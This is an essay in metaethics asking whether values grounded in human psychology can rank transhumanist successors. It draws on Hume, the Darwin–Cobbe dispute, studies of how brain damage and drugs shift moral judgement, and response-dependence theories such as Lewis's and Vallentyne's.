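# Can values be judged better or worse from outside the human psychology that grounds them?

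## What does it mean to judge values from outside the psychology they came from?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. Philosophers in this field go beyond the ordinary ethical question of whether it is wrong to break a promise and ask what sort of fact, if any, the wrongness is. Many answer that moral values rest on human psychology, meaning what people feel, want and admire, and therefore on how the human brain works. This raises a problem about successors, which are beings that descend from or replace present humans and have a different psychology. If human psychology makes some things good and others bad, it is hard to see what could make a successor better or worse than the humans before it.

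The problem came up on Futurisms, a blog on the website of the journal The New Atlantis that criticized transhumanism, the movement to remake the human body and mind with technology. Charles Rubin, one of the blog's writers, had posted a photograph of the actress Audrey Hepburn leaping in the air, under the title *Does Anybody Seriously Think We Can Do Better than This?* Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, commented that judgements of goodness are not objective truths and reflect only "subjective facts about the structure of our own minds". He argued that people who modified their minds could therefore come to appreciate kinds of beauty and wonder that nobody can appreciate now. Another commenter, Brendan Foht, asked what reason anyone could have, beforehand, for choosing these new kinds of goodness if goodness depends wholly on how history and biology happened to shape human minds.

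### The argument in steps

Foht's question condenses an argument that is easier to assess line by line. In this argument, one thing grounds another when the second holds because of the first. For example, people's willingness to accept a banknote grounds its status as money. A standard is a measure by which something counts as better or worse.

1. Human psychology grounds values: things are good or bad because of facts about how human minds work.
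2. The successor lacks that psychology.
3. To call one thing better than another is to rank the two by some standard.
4. Without human psychology, no standard remains by which to rank the successor against humans.
5. So the claim that the successor is better has no content.

The argument is exactly as strong if "worse" replaces "better" in the last line. A critic of transhumanism who endorses all five lines therefore can't consistently call the change a loss. The New Atlantis blogger who reported the exchange did not want to give up such judgements, and described transhumanists as people with a warped value system, which presupposes a standard. The blogger accused transhumanists of inconsistency. They dismiss the old values as arbitrary to clear the way for modification, but the dismissal removes their own reasons for modification along with everyone else's reasons against it. That is a fair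 objection to anyone who accepts the first line, but it doesn't support the first line itself.

Philosophers disagree about which line to reject. Robust realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels, wants or believes, reject line 1 outright. Constitutivists object to the word "human" in it because they think some norms bind every agent. On their view, following these norms is part of being an agent, so the norms would also bind a successor that acts for reasons. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but that there are no such facts. If they are right, there is nothing for psychology to ground, and the successor is not a special case.

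Naturalism is the view that moral facts, if there are any, are facts of the kind the sciences study. Naturalists need not accept line 1, because they can find those facts outside human psychology. *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin, 2008) discusses the transhumanist David Pearce, who holds that happiness is entirely a matter of brain chemistry and that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. He thinks the duty to abolish suffering covers mice caught by cats and any creatures that suffer on other planets. His standard is natural, and it applies to every brain that can suffer, human or not.

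Line 2 is an empirical claim, and a successor descended from humans might keep much of their psychology. Believers in response-dependence, who hold that a thing is good because certain beings would respond to it in a certain way, disagree about line 4. They have to say whose responses count once the responders change. If present human responses remain the standard, line 4 is false. If each kind of being sets its own standard, then neither humans nor their successors have a further one for ranking those standards. Philosophers who base goodness on the nature of a kind of creature are in a similar position. Line 3 is the least disputed, though someone who thinks that people who call something "better" are only expressing a preference might object to it.

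### What "grounded in the brain" can mean

Much of Line 1's appeal comes from an ambiguity. Saying that values are grounded in the brain can mean that the brain causes moral judgements, that it makes them true, or that it is how people come to know them. The argument depends on the claim about truth, but most of the scientific evidence people cite is primarily about causes.

Arithmetic shows why the difference matters. When someone adds 7 and 5, activity in the brain produces the answer 12, and a brain injury might lead the same person to answer 13. The brain therefore causes this judgement as surely as it causes any moral judgement, but nobody concludes that the injury changed the sum. A species whose brains reliably produced 13 would be bad at adding, or would be using "13" as its name for 12. A pocket calculator gets 12 without neurons. People need brains to know the sum, but 7 and 5 would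 make 12 even if nobody knew it, much as Jupiter had moons before anyone had a telescope to see them.

A headache, unlike a sum, depends on the state of a person's nervous system. A drug that changes that state in the right way ends the headache itself, not just the person's belief that they have one. Here the brain both produces the judgement and determines whether it is true. Because brains produce judgements about both sums and headaches, the fact that they also produce moral judgements does not show which of the two morality resembles. The arithmetic example shows only that a judgement's truth need not depend on the brain that produces it. It would take further argument to show whether moral claims have the same independence.

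Writers on human enhancement often shift from one sense to another without saying so. *Genetic Modification and Human Ontology*, a post on the blog Cognitive Philosophy, begins with the observation that anything humans can value depends on their psychology, neurophysiology and biology. That is a claim about what humans are able to value. The author then warns that if ethical truth is contingent on the type of organism, altering the organism will alter what is ethical, which is a claim about what makes moral statements true. The author adds that biology constrains ethics without wholly determining it, but the warning still depends heavily on the condition that ethical truth varies with the type of organism.

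The same post illustrates this with two imaginary species. In one, the young reach healthy adulthood only if nobody shows them affection, because kindness damages their development. The author supposes that these aliens would think it grossly immoral to treat children lovingly. A reader objected that the case is less foreign than it looks, because humans recognise the motive of doing what is best for another, and only the means differ. The author largely conceded this. The other species is solitary and finds no value in family, friendship or community, and the author doubts that humans can make any statement about how its members ought to treat one another. This case is harder because no familiar motive underlies the strange behaviour. The author declines to defend the verdict, so the post leaves the making-true claim unsupported where it most needs support.

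Given these distinctions, judging values from outside a psychology means using a standard whose authority does not come from that psychology. The question is whether a judge can do this. Judging with no psychology at all is impossible, but only for the trivial reason that judging, like adding, takes a mind. Describing a psychology from outside is a separate activity. A biologist from another planet could describe human values completely and accurately without holding any view on whether they are good.

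### Better by what measure, and for whom

"Better" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means better by a stated standard. A successor that multiplies large numbers faster than any human is better by the standard of multiplication speed, and so is a calculator. Such comparisons are always possible because anyone can pick a measure and apply it to anything, including beings who do not care about it. Humans and successors can each rank the other by their own standards.

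At other times "better" means better for someone. Damp and darkness are better for a salamander than for a cat. In this sense, a modification might be better for the person who undergoes it, and a successor's life might go better for the successor than any human's life goes for that human. If successors replaced humans altogether, the result could be very good for the successors without being good for any human.

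People also use "better" without qualification. When they say that a world without smallpox is simply better than a world with it, they expect anyone who understands the matter to have some reason to agree.

Once we distinguish these senses, line 4 of the argument is false as stated. Many standards remain after human psychology has gone, in the sense that anyone who knows what human standards were can still apply them. The critic needs the narrower claim that no remaining standard has authority over both humans and their successors. It follows only that "better without qualification" can't be used to compare the two. "Better by human standards" and "better for the successor" still have meaning.

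Foht's question then has at least a modest answer. People deciding whether to modify their minds can draw on the reasons their present values give them. Anissimov was relying on such reasons, since humans already prize beauty and wonder. But present values recommend new experiences only to the extent that those experiences would count as wonder by present standards, which is a problem for Anissimov because he was recommending experiences that present humans lack the equipment to appreciate. A participant in the thread under the Hepburn photograph remarked that he would not know how to judge whether anything on another planet was an improvement on her. His worry was about knowledge, and there may be a fact about which of two things is better even when nobody can tell. A critic who wants to show that the comparison is incoherent therefore has to show more than that it is difficult.

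Rubin had made a related complaint before the exchange on the blog. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, answering common questions about transhumanism, calls it noble to change nature "for the better" and admits that the qualification is crucial. Rubin argued that the qualification becomes less clear as the changes go deeper. Health, happiness and long life are familiar aims, but a project that rebuilds human beings will also change what those words mean, in ways that people may be unable to comprehend now. Pearce predicts that the euphoric people of the future would see ordinary human psychology as a tragic mental illness. Rubin asks us to imagine a fleet of happy aliens arriving on Earth to carry out the reconstruction. Humans would presumably be alarmed, and Pearce would attribute their alarm to a poor evolutionary inheritance. Each side would be judging the other by its own values. Neither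 the humans' alarm beforehand nor their contentment afterward would show whether the aliens were right, since the reconstruction was designed to produce that contentment.

### Hume's superior beings

The worry is much older than transhumanism. On March 16, 1740, while preparing the volume on morals of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume sent a passage from it to Francis Hutcheson, professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, and asked whether he had put the point too strongly. Hume wrote that when you call a character vicious, you mean only that, "from the particular constitution of your nature", you feel blame when you think of it. He compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities in objects.

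Later in the letter, Hume reluctantly concluded that morality "regards only human Nature & human Life" if sentiment alone determines it. If reason determined morality, it would be the same for all rational beings. But only experience could show that two kinds of being share the same sentiments, and people have no experience of beings superior to themselves. He suggested that such beings may have given humans moral feelings as a guide to life, just as they gave them bodily sensations, without having either themselves.

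Hume was thinking of God, but his reasoning applies almost unchanged to successors. He first claims that superior beings may not share human sentiments, which is a matter of what anyone could find out. He then claims that if they do not, human morality does not apply to them. This second claim follows only if sentiment makes moral judgements true, rather than merely causing them.

The letter leaves aside how humans and such beings should treat each other. David McNaughton (1991), in *The Importance of Being Human*, separates the issues with a formula from the philosopher Cora Diamond: we *x*s assess together conduct and character as it affects ourselves and our fellow *y*s. The *x*s are those who can share a moral point of view and argue from within it. The *y*s are those whose treatment matters. Many people would count cows among the *y*s, but nobody counts them among the *x*s. McNaughton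 reads Hume's letter as a question about the *x*s, and the puzzle about successors is also chiefly about the *x*s. Someone could be sure that torturing a successor would be wrong and still have no idea whether the two of them could settle a moral disagreement.

### Darwin's bees and Cobbe's reply

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect reached roughly the human level. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy with its fellows. An animal with a developed mind constantly recalls its past actions, and it feels dissatisfied when it remembers following a brief, strong impulse such as hunger over a social instinct that is always present. Language then allows the community to express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them. This process doesn't determine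 what the animal will feel it ought to do. If humans grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. The bee would still have an "inward monitor", a feeling that she ought to have followed the more enduring instinct.

Frances Power Cobbe, a moral philosopher and campaigner for women's rights and animal welfare, answered Darwin within months in *Darwinism in Morals* (1871). She believed in a moral law that binds all free agents in the universe and that people know by intuition, but she accepted that different creatures could have different duties. She compared ethics with geometry. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field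 to find out whether it is such a triangle. In the same way, she argued, we know by intuition that we should be benevolent, and we learn from experience what benevolence requires here and now. There would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food, and no crime of murder among immortals. Cobbe would have had no quarrel with Darwin if he had meant only that other conditions would bring other duties. She objected because he seemed to let the principles themselves change, since no stretching of benevolence could include worker bees killing the drones. People had thought of the moral sense, she wrote, as a compass that wavers but points to "one true Pole", and now they were to believe that there is no pole and that the needle is equally trustworthy wherever it points.

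This distinction between a principle and its application is the essay's most useful idea. It explains the case of the aliens whose children cannot bear kindness, where the principle is the same but the circumstances differ, and it separates such cases from those that really threaten a common standard. Her other arguments are weaker. She called the consequences of Darwin's view fatal to morality and religion, because even God might then have a moral code that included cruelty. Hume had the same thought about superior beings, and Darwin's view could be true even if its consequences are alarming.

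Cobbe also appealed to history. She argued that peoples who killed infants or the old because it was useful had never come to regard the killing as a duty. Her own 1874 essay contains evidence against this. In it she repeated a missionary's story of a young Fijian who explained, as his living mother walked in her own funeral procession, that her sons "ought to put her to death" now that she had lived long enough. Such reports are second-hand, and the Victorians read them with considerable prejudice. But even if this one is accurate, she could have replied that the sons were applying benevolence to old age as they understood it. All her examples come from human beings, however, and the bees were supposed to show what would happen to creatures of another kind.

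Darwin thought Cobbe had misread him. Emma Darwin passed on his answer in a letter to Cobbe of 14 April 1871, saying that the principle of acting for the good of the community would still prevail in the imaginary hive. Darwin (1874) returned to the point in the second edition, objecting that Cobbe had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had meanwhile suggested that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution to the hive's population problem. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had resorted to female infanticide.

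If Darwin's answer works, bees and humans share a principle, and the killing of drones is one of its applications. That would bring him surprisingly close to Cobbe. But his answer confuses a cause with a justification. If an instinct spread because it served the hive, that explains why the bee has it, but not whether serving the hive is what makes an action right. The principle also can't settle the one disagreement that came up. Sidgwick's milder solution is an improvement if the drones' suffering counts, and "the good of the community" does not determine whether it does. The principle also wouldn't apply to a successor with no social instincts, because Darwin's argument covers only social animals.

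Alison Stone finds in *Frances Power Cobbe* that Cobbe gave the emotions, especially sympathy, more weight in morality after the dispute with Darwin. In the 1874 essay, Cobbe argued that humans acquired sympathy late. She thought early humans mostly felt something like anger at the sight of another's pain, and that sympathy spread slowly from the tribe to the nation and beyond. This changed the very feelings that people judge with, but she readily called it progress because she believed that the moral law had been the same throughout. A naturalist who accepts her history and thinks that human feelings ground human values needs some other reason to call the growth of sympathy an improvement.

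## How far do human moral values depend on the human brain?

Cobbe thought that sympathy had spread through the human race over many centuries. Researchers can now study people whose feelings for others changed within a lifetime, or a few hours, because an injury, a drug or an electrode altered their brains. Most have measured the effect on moral judgement by asking rather odd questions about whether to harm one person to save several.

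### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the brain's midline. People need it for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six adults with damage to this region on both sides, caused by a burst aneurysm in four and tumour surgery in two. Their intellect was largely intact, and such patients generally still know their society's moral rules. In daily life, though, five of the six had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve who had none.

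Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The remaining 21 were "personal" dilemmas and involved more emotionally charged acts, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The patients answered the first two kinds much like the other two groups. On the personal dilemmas, their odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the group with other brain damage.

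The whole difference came from 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas. In the other eight, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient refused, as did almost everyone in the comparison groups. The 13 harder cases involved doing something strongly aversive to save a larger number of lives, as when a parent can save a group of people only by smothering a baby. In these cases, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of the comparison groups, although the difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two explicit rules, to avoid harming people and to save as many as possible. These rules conflict only in the harder cases, where patients without the usual horror at the act would follow the second rule more often.

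Six patients is a small sample, but other teams have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine papers on people with prefrontal lesions, frontal brain injuries or a dementia that attacks the frontal lobes. In all nine, the patients were more willing than comparison groups to accept the harm. There is also some evidence that emotional arousal may be part of the mechanism. Healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas, a sign of arousal, are less willing to endorse the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage endorse it without showing that response first, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. These patients also pay less attention to intentions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*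 (2018) describes experiments in which they judged attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome.

Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect on moral judgments. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others significantly less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more arousal than usual. Brain disease can also affect judgments in easier cases. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), a systematic review, includes a comparison of 13 people with frontotemporal dementia and 19 healthy people. The people with dementia were more willing to accept harm in low-conflict personal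 dilemmas, where the six patients in the earlier experiment had never accepted it.

It is doubtful that the patients with ventromedial damage lost their compassion, and also doubtful that they became utilitarians, people who think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) had 13 such patients choose 40 times between describing how a refugee child in a photograph looked and concentrating on what the child felt. They expected the patients to avoid the second task, but the patients chose it 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. A test this small could have missed a modest difference, and it measured willingness to empathise in a laboratory rather than skill at it. On the other hand, *Human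 ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) reports that 25 patients put less physical effort than comparison groups into earning rewards for another person. Damage to the middle of the region reduced helpfulness, while damage towards its side increased it.

The patients' behaviour with money suggests that they have not become utilitarians. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which leaves both players with less money. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object more generally to calling a "yes" answer utilitarian. They argue that researchers who do so assume that only two kinds of reasoning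 are at work, that each kind always yields the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. Someone who would push the man off the bridge may have reasoned about total welfare, followed some other principle, or answered more or less at random. This criticism undermines a popular theory in which an emotional process competes with a calculating one, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people with this damage answer certain questions differently.

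### Drugs and hormones

Drugs allow a cleaner test than brain injuries because their effects are temporary and researchers can assign them at random. Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave healthy volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of the brain chemical serotonin. Each volunteer also took a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. After citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that almost the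 entire effect on judgement came from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy. This empathy result needs more support than the overall effect on judgement, because splitting 24 people into two groups leaves very few in each.

Siegel and Crockett also note that serotonin helps people and animals hold back from acting when they expect something unpleasant, which makes the drug's effect harder to interpret. In most dilemmas, people judge whether an action is permissible, so a drug that made them more hesitant could make them say no more often without making them care more about the victim. In one experiment Siegel and Crockett discuss, negative emotion made people more likely to say that harming one person to save many was impermissible, but also more likely to say that *not* harming that person was impermissible, when that was the question. These people seem to have become more inclined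 to say no to whatever the experimenters asked.

A later experiment is less open to this worry. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, had people trade money against pain to themselves or to someone else. In the serotonin part, 89 healthy volunteers took either citalopram or a placebo, and those on citalopram were more averse to causing pain to either party. This supports the 2010 result with a larger sample and a different task, but does not directly replicate it.

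Evidence on other substances is thinner. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (2024), a systematic review, found only one trial on moral decisions, in which the beta-blocker propranolol made people more likely to judge harmful acts unacceptable. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024), volunteers who took the hormone oxytocin felt more guilt and shame about deliberate harm and were less willing to endorse it, whatever the justification. Oxytocin increased guilt and shame most in people with low empathy, whereas citalopram had its largest effect in people with high empathy. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of cortisol, oxytocin and testosterone and found a trend towards an association between these hormones and moral judgment, which varied with the person and the situation.

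Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, found that dampening negative emotion with a drug changed what people said they would do but not what they thought was right. This matters for the lesion evidence because Koenigs and colleagues had asked people whether they would do something, not whether it would be right.

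Some philosophers have argued over whether citalopram makes people morally better. John Harris and Sarah Chan thought it might make them worse. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, would have acted if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the dilemmas in the experiment involved harm to innocent people, often with no agreed solution, and that they tell us little about stopping an attacker, which nearly everyone approves of. The experimenters measured only how people's answers changed. Both sides judge the drug by views they already hold about how people ought to behave.

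### A choice between two states of mind

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had to choose which of two brain states to live in. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to control movement. Three years later, at 62, he was in hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled his Parkinson's symptoms adequately while keeping his mind clear.

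That left him to choose between living in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, and living in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment only while the stimulation was off, so they accepted the decision he made in that state. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and the hospital had him legally committed, as he wished.

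The patient's decision supports only limited conclusions. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls her reading speculative because it does not rest on anything he said. He may simply have preferred walking to lying in bed. He was also in a better position than most people who consider altering their minds, because he had already lived in both states. The effect was reversible too, which *No going back?* identifies as the reason he could make the decision himself.

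The doctors had to give one of the patient's two states authority over the other, and competence gave them a principled way to choose. Someone is competent if he understands his situation and can weigh the consequences. A man who cannot grasp that he is ruining himself is wrong about a fact, whatever he values. The doctors could therefore trust the unstimulated patient's decision without judging his values better than the manic patient's. Their test would not help with a successor who understood everything but cared about different things, because the successor would pass it.

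### From caring for kin to moral norms

These cases show that the brain affects moral judgements, but they don't explain why human brains produce them. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, proposes an explanation in *Braintrust* (2011). Animals have neural circuits that help keep them alive through hunger, fear and pain. In mammals, she argues, evolution modified these circuits so that mothers care about their helpless young as well as themselves. A mother feels distress when her young are in danger or out of reach, and relief when they are safe. Churchland's account of this attachment relies heavily on oxytocin. In some social species, small further changes extended this concern to mates, other relatives and companions.

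Morality takes more than caring about others, and Churchland adds three capacities: working out what others feel and intend, learning the group's practices through approval and disapproval, and solving practical problems, including the many that arise from living together. Suppose families who care mostly about their own children share a single well. In a drought they need a rule about who draws water and when, and if a rule works, the children grow up feeling that it is wrong to break it. On this account, norms are solutions to problems of social life that people find and pass on because they care about one another. Norms differ from place to place partly because those problems differ.

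The usual objection is that this account gives the history of norms but not their justification. Attachment to kin helps explain why parents sacrifice themselves for their children, but it also helps explain nepotism and indifference to strangers. Since the same circuits lie behind all of these, we need something other than the circuits to decide which to encourage. Churchland accepts Hume's point that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is, but replies that practical reasoning is rarely deduction. People weigh many facts and concerns at once and look for a solution that satisfies them reasonably well, and some solutions really are better than others.

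This account describes well how people reason, and it works as long as they agree about what counts as a solution. The families at the well all want their children to live, but one rule may save the most lives while another gives each family an equal share. Choosing between them requires some view about fairness, which the account was supposed to explain. Shook and Giordano (2014), who also want to base metaethics on the brain and social sciences, acknowledge this problem in their own field. In *A principled and cosmopolitan neuroethics*, they say that a "purely descriptive" science of morality seems possible only to people who have already taken some common notion of morality to be correct.

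Churchland's account makes successors look more puzzling. If norms are solutions to the problems of creatures who care for their young and depend on each other, a being that did neither would have different problems. Human norms did not develop to solve those problems, so failing to solve them would not make the norms mistaken.

### Bakker's argument from stable backgrounds

The novelist R. Scott Bakker thinks that redesigning minds would do something more drastic than change people's values. It would stop moral thinking from working. He set out the argument in a 2015 comment, which the blog post *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* reproduces. It turns on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts. People who see someone crying usually infer that the person is upset. They know nothing about the nerves involved and don't need to, as long as tears and distress keep going together. In outline,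 the argument runs:

1. Shortcuts work only against a stable background that their users take for granted.
2. People understand one another by means of shortcuts.
3. So people can understand one another only against a stable background.
4. Transhumanism transforms that background.
5. So under transhumanism, social understanding collapses.

Bakker applies this to all thinking in terms of beliefs, desires and meanings, and moral thinking is full of those. He says that once people can alter their brains at will, the links between cues and what they indicate will vary endlessly, making the cues useless and this kind of thinking "impossible". He uses the term "crash space" for a situation in which familiar mental tools seem to fit a problem but fail to solve it.

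He also wrote a short story called "Crash Space", in which people have almost complete control over their own emotions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had asked him for the story, explains why that would be dangerous. Guilt restrains people only because they cannot switch it off. Someone who turned it down a little would have less guilt to stop them from turning it down further, so a reckless moment could start a slide that would be hard to reverse. Schwitzgebel adds that if people could split into a million individuals the day before an election and merge again the day after, it would be hard to say what "one person, one vote" requires.

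Schwitzgebel is sympathetic to Bakker, but his examples support a weaker conclusion than "impossible". He says that the slide into recklessness *could* happen. In the voting case, people could see that the rule had failed, because they would know that its purpose was to give everyone an equal say. Even if they had no idea what to replace it with, they would be thinking morally when they noticed the problem.

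Bakker's argument has a gap between lines 4 and 5. Line 4 is the claim that the background changes, but a collapse would follow only if it changed so thoroughly and constantly that nobody could find new cues to replace the old ones. A single redesign that gave everyone a new but stable psychology would make many old shortcuts unreliable, but people could then learn others. They already do this on a small scale. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face, so strangers take a patient for bored or unfriendly, while the patient's family learns to listen to the voice or to ask. Bakker expects people to go on understanding causes and mechanisms, and that would help them discover which new cues to trust. How far moral thinking would fail therefore depends on how fast minds change compared with how fast people can learn about them, and the argument as he states it includes no premise about either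 speed.

The brain-damaged patients had lost much of the emotional response that normally guides social judgement, yet they answered as other people did on most of the 50 scenarios. This is rough evidence against the idea that moral thinking collapses whenever part of its background changes. Their lives outside the laboratory give Bakker more support. Scheffer and colleagues recall a patient known as EVR, a happily married father and community leader whose personality changed profoundly after an operation on a brain tumour, and who lost his respect for social conventions. His case suggests that answers to written questions can make a person's moral abilities look sturdier than they are. But EVR lived among people whose minds had not changed, so his situation differs from the one Bakker describes, in which everyone's mind has changed.

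### What a changed judgement leaves open

All of this evidence comes from humans who learned a human language and grew up among other people. The changes in their judgements are real but narrow. Koenigs and colleagues found their largest effect on 13 dilemmas that healthy people also disagree about, and citalopram only made volunteers somewhat more reluctant to accept a harm that many people reject anyway. Nobody in these experiments came to believe, as Darwin's imaginary bees did, that killing their brothers was a sacred duty. A successor might differ from us far more than any of these patients differ from their neighbours, so we cannot predict what it would value from small shifts among humans.

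Even a much larger shift would not show which moral judgements, if any, are true. A woman might say before a brain injury that it would be wrong to push the man off the bridge, and afterwards that it would be right. The injury may have destroyed her ability to see that the act is wrong, or it may have removed a squeamishness that had kept her from seeing that five deaths are worse than one. There may also have been no moral truth for her to see. A researcher would record the same two answers and the same damaged tissue in each case. Calling the change "damage" doesn't show that her new judgement is false, because tissue can be damaged without the judgement being false. Those who think that human responses make acts right or wrong would also have to choose between her old responses and her new ones.

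## If our responses make things good, would changing the responses change what is good?

When everyone's responses change, we face the same choice between old and new responses as in the injured woman's case. People who accept response-dependence, the view that responses make things good or wrong, have dealt with this choice in several incompatible ways.

### The formula and its blanks

Peter Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the general form of such theories. For wrongness, it is roughly this:

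*x* is wrong if and only if any being of sort B would disapprove of *x* on considering it under conditions C.

The theory has little content until someone fills in B and C, and they can be filled in very badly. Antti Kauppinen's *Response-Dependence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a theory that makes an action's wrongness depend on whether J. Edgar Hoover, just out of bed, would have snickered at it.

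If B and C are filled in sensibly, the formula is attractive because it locates morality in the attitudes of beings with minds, so nobody has to believe in mysterious moral facts that exist apart from them. It also allows individuals and whole societies to be mistaken, because they may not be beings of sort B or may not be in conditions C. For example, someone who approves of a war without knowing how many people it has killed is presumably not in conditions C.

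A philosopher who thinks wrongness has nothing to do with minds could also accept the formula, as long as beings of sort B are good at detecting wrongness. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, therefore stresses the direction of explanation. Response-dependence theorists think the disapproval makes the action wrong, while their opponents think the wrongness produces the disapproval in creatures sensitive to it. Response-dependence theorists also can't define B as "beings who always get it right". Vallentyne points out that this kind of definition would make even squareness depend on responses, since a thing is square if and only if a perfect detector of squares would perceive it as square.

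### Lewis's theory of value

The philosopher David Lewis defined value in general rather than wrongness. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), first published in 1989, he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires smoking without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with a thing, meaning that they have imagined as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like. Someone who longs for fame but has pictured only the applause is not in those conditions, and may be wrong about whether fame is a value. The theory thus allows for values that people have not yet recognised, which is why Bostrom could later use it to defend enhancement.

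Lewis wrote that his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. The theory is therefore a detailed version of the claim that human psychology grounds values, which is the first line of the argument against calling a successor better. In a passage that Koons quotes, Lewis observed that people with a different psychology could have prized "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else", even under ideal conditions, and asked whether those things would then have been values. He thought that his theory did not quite imply that they would, but that it came "too close for comfort".

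### A drug that makes people approve of cruelty

Suppose that in 2100 a drug gets into the world's water supply, and from then on everyone approves of cruelty for fun. The drug does not reduce anyone's ability to suffer. In 2110 a crowd kicks a dog in the street, and every onlooker approves. Vallentyne discusses similar cases, such as a change in the atmosphere that leads people to approve of torture, and calls this the problem of "depraved reactions".

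One way to fill in B is to use whoever is alive at the time of the action, taken just as they are. This account is unfixed, because the responses that count vary with the action. It implies that kicking the dog would have been wrong in 2090 but is not wrong in 2110. More strangely, it implies that releasing the drug in 2100 was wrong, because people then still hated cruelty and would have disapproved, but that topping up the supply in 2110 isn't wrong. Slipping people an antidote in 2110 probably is wrong, because they would disapprove of anyone who took away their enjoyment. A government could even use the drug to stop cruelty from being wrong without reducing the cruelty itself.

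Vallentyne says that such verdicts strike us as crazy. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, makes the same point about slavery, which would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. Vallentyne does partly defend the unfixed account. People sometimes assess an agent from the agent's own perspective, and from its own perspective the crowd does nothing it has any reason to regret. But someone who asks whether the dog ought to be kicked is usually asking about more than the crowd's perspective.

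The unfixed account also has trouble with exceptions, because the formula requires *any* being of sort B to disapprove. If one person in a thousand were immune to the drug, the kicking would be neither wrong, since most people would approve of it, nor permissible, since a few would not. Vallentyne can accept such a middle category as long as it stays small.

A fixed account uses the same chosen set of responses no matter who acts or when. Suppose a theorist chooses the responses of people today. When people today think about a crowd kicking a dog for fun in 2110, they disapprove, so the kicking is wrong. They would also disapprove of the drug's release, because it would lead to cruelty and because they don't want to become people who enjoy cruelty. The change is therefore for the worse, regardless of the crowd's approval.

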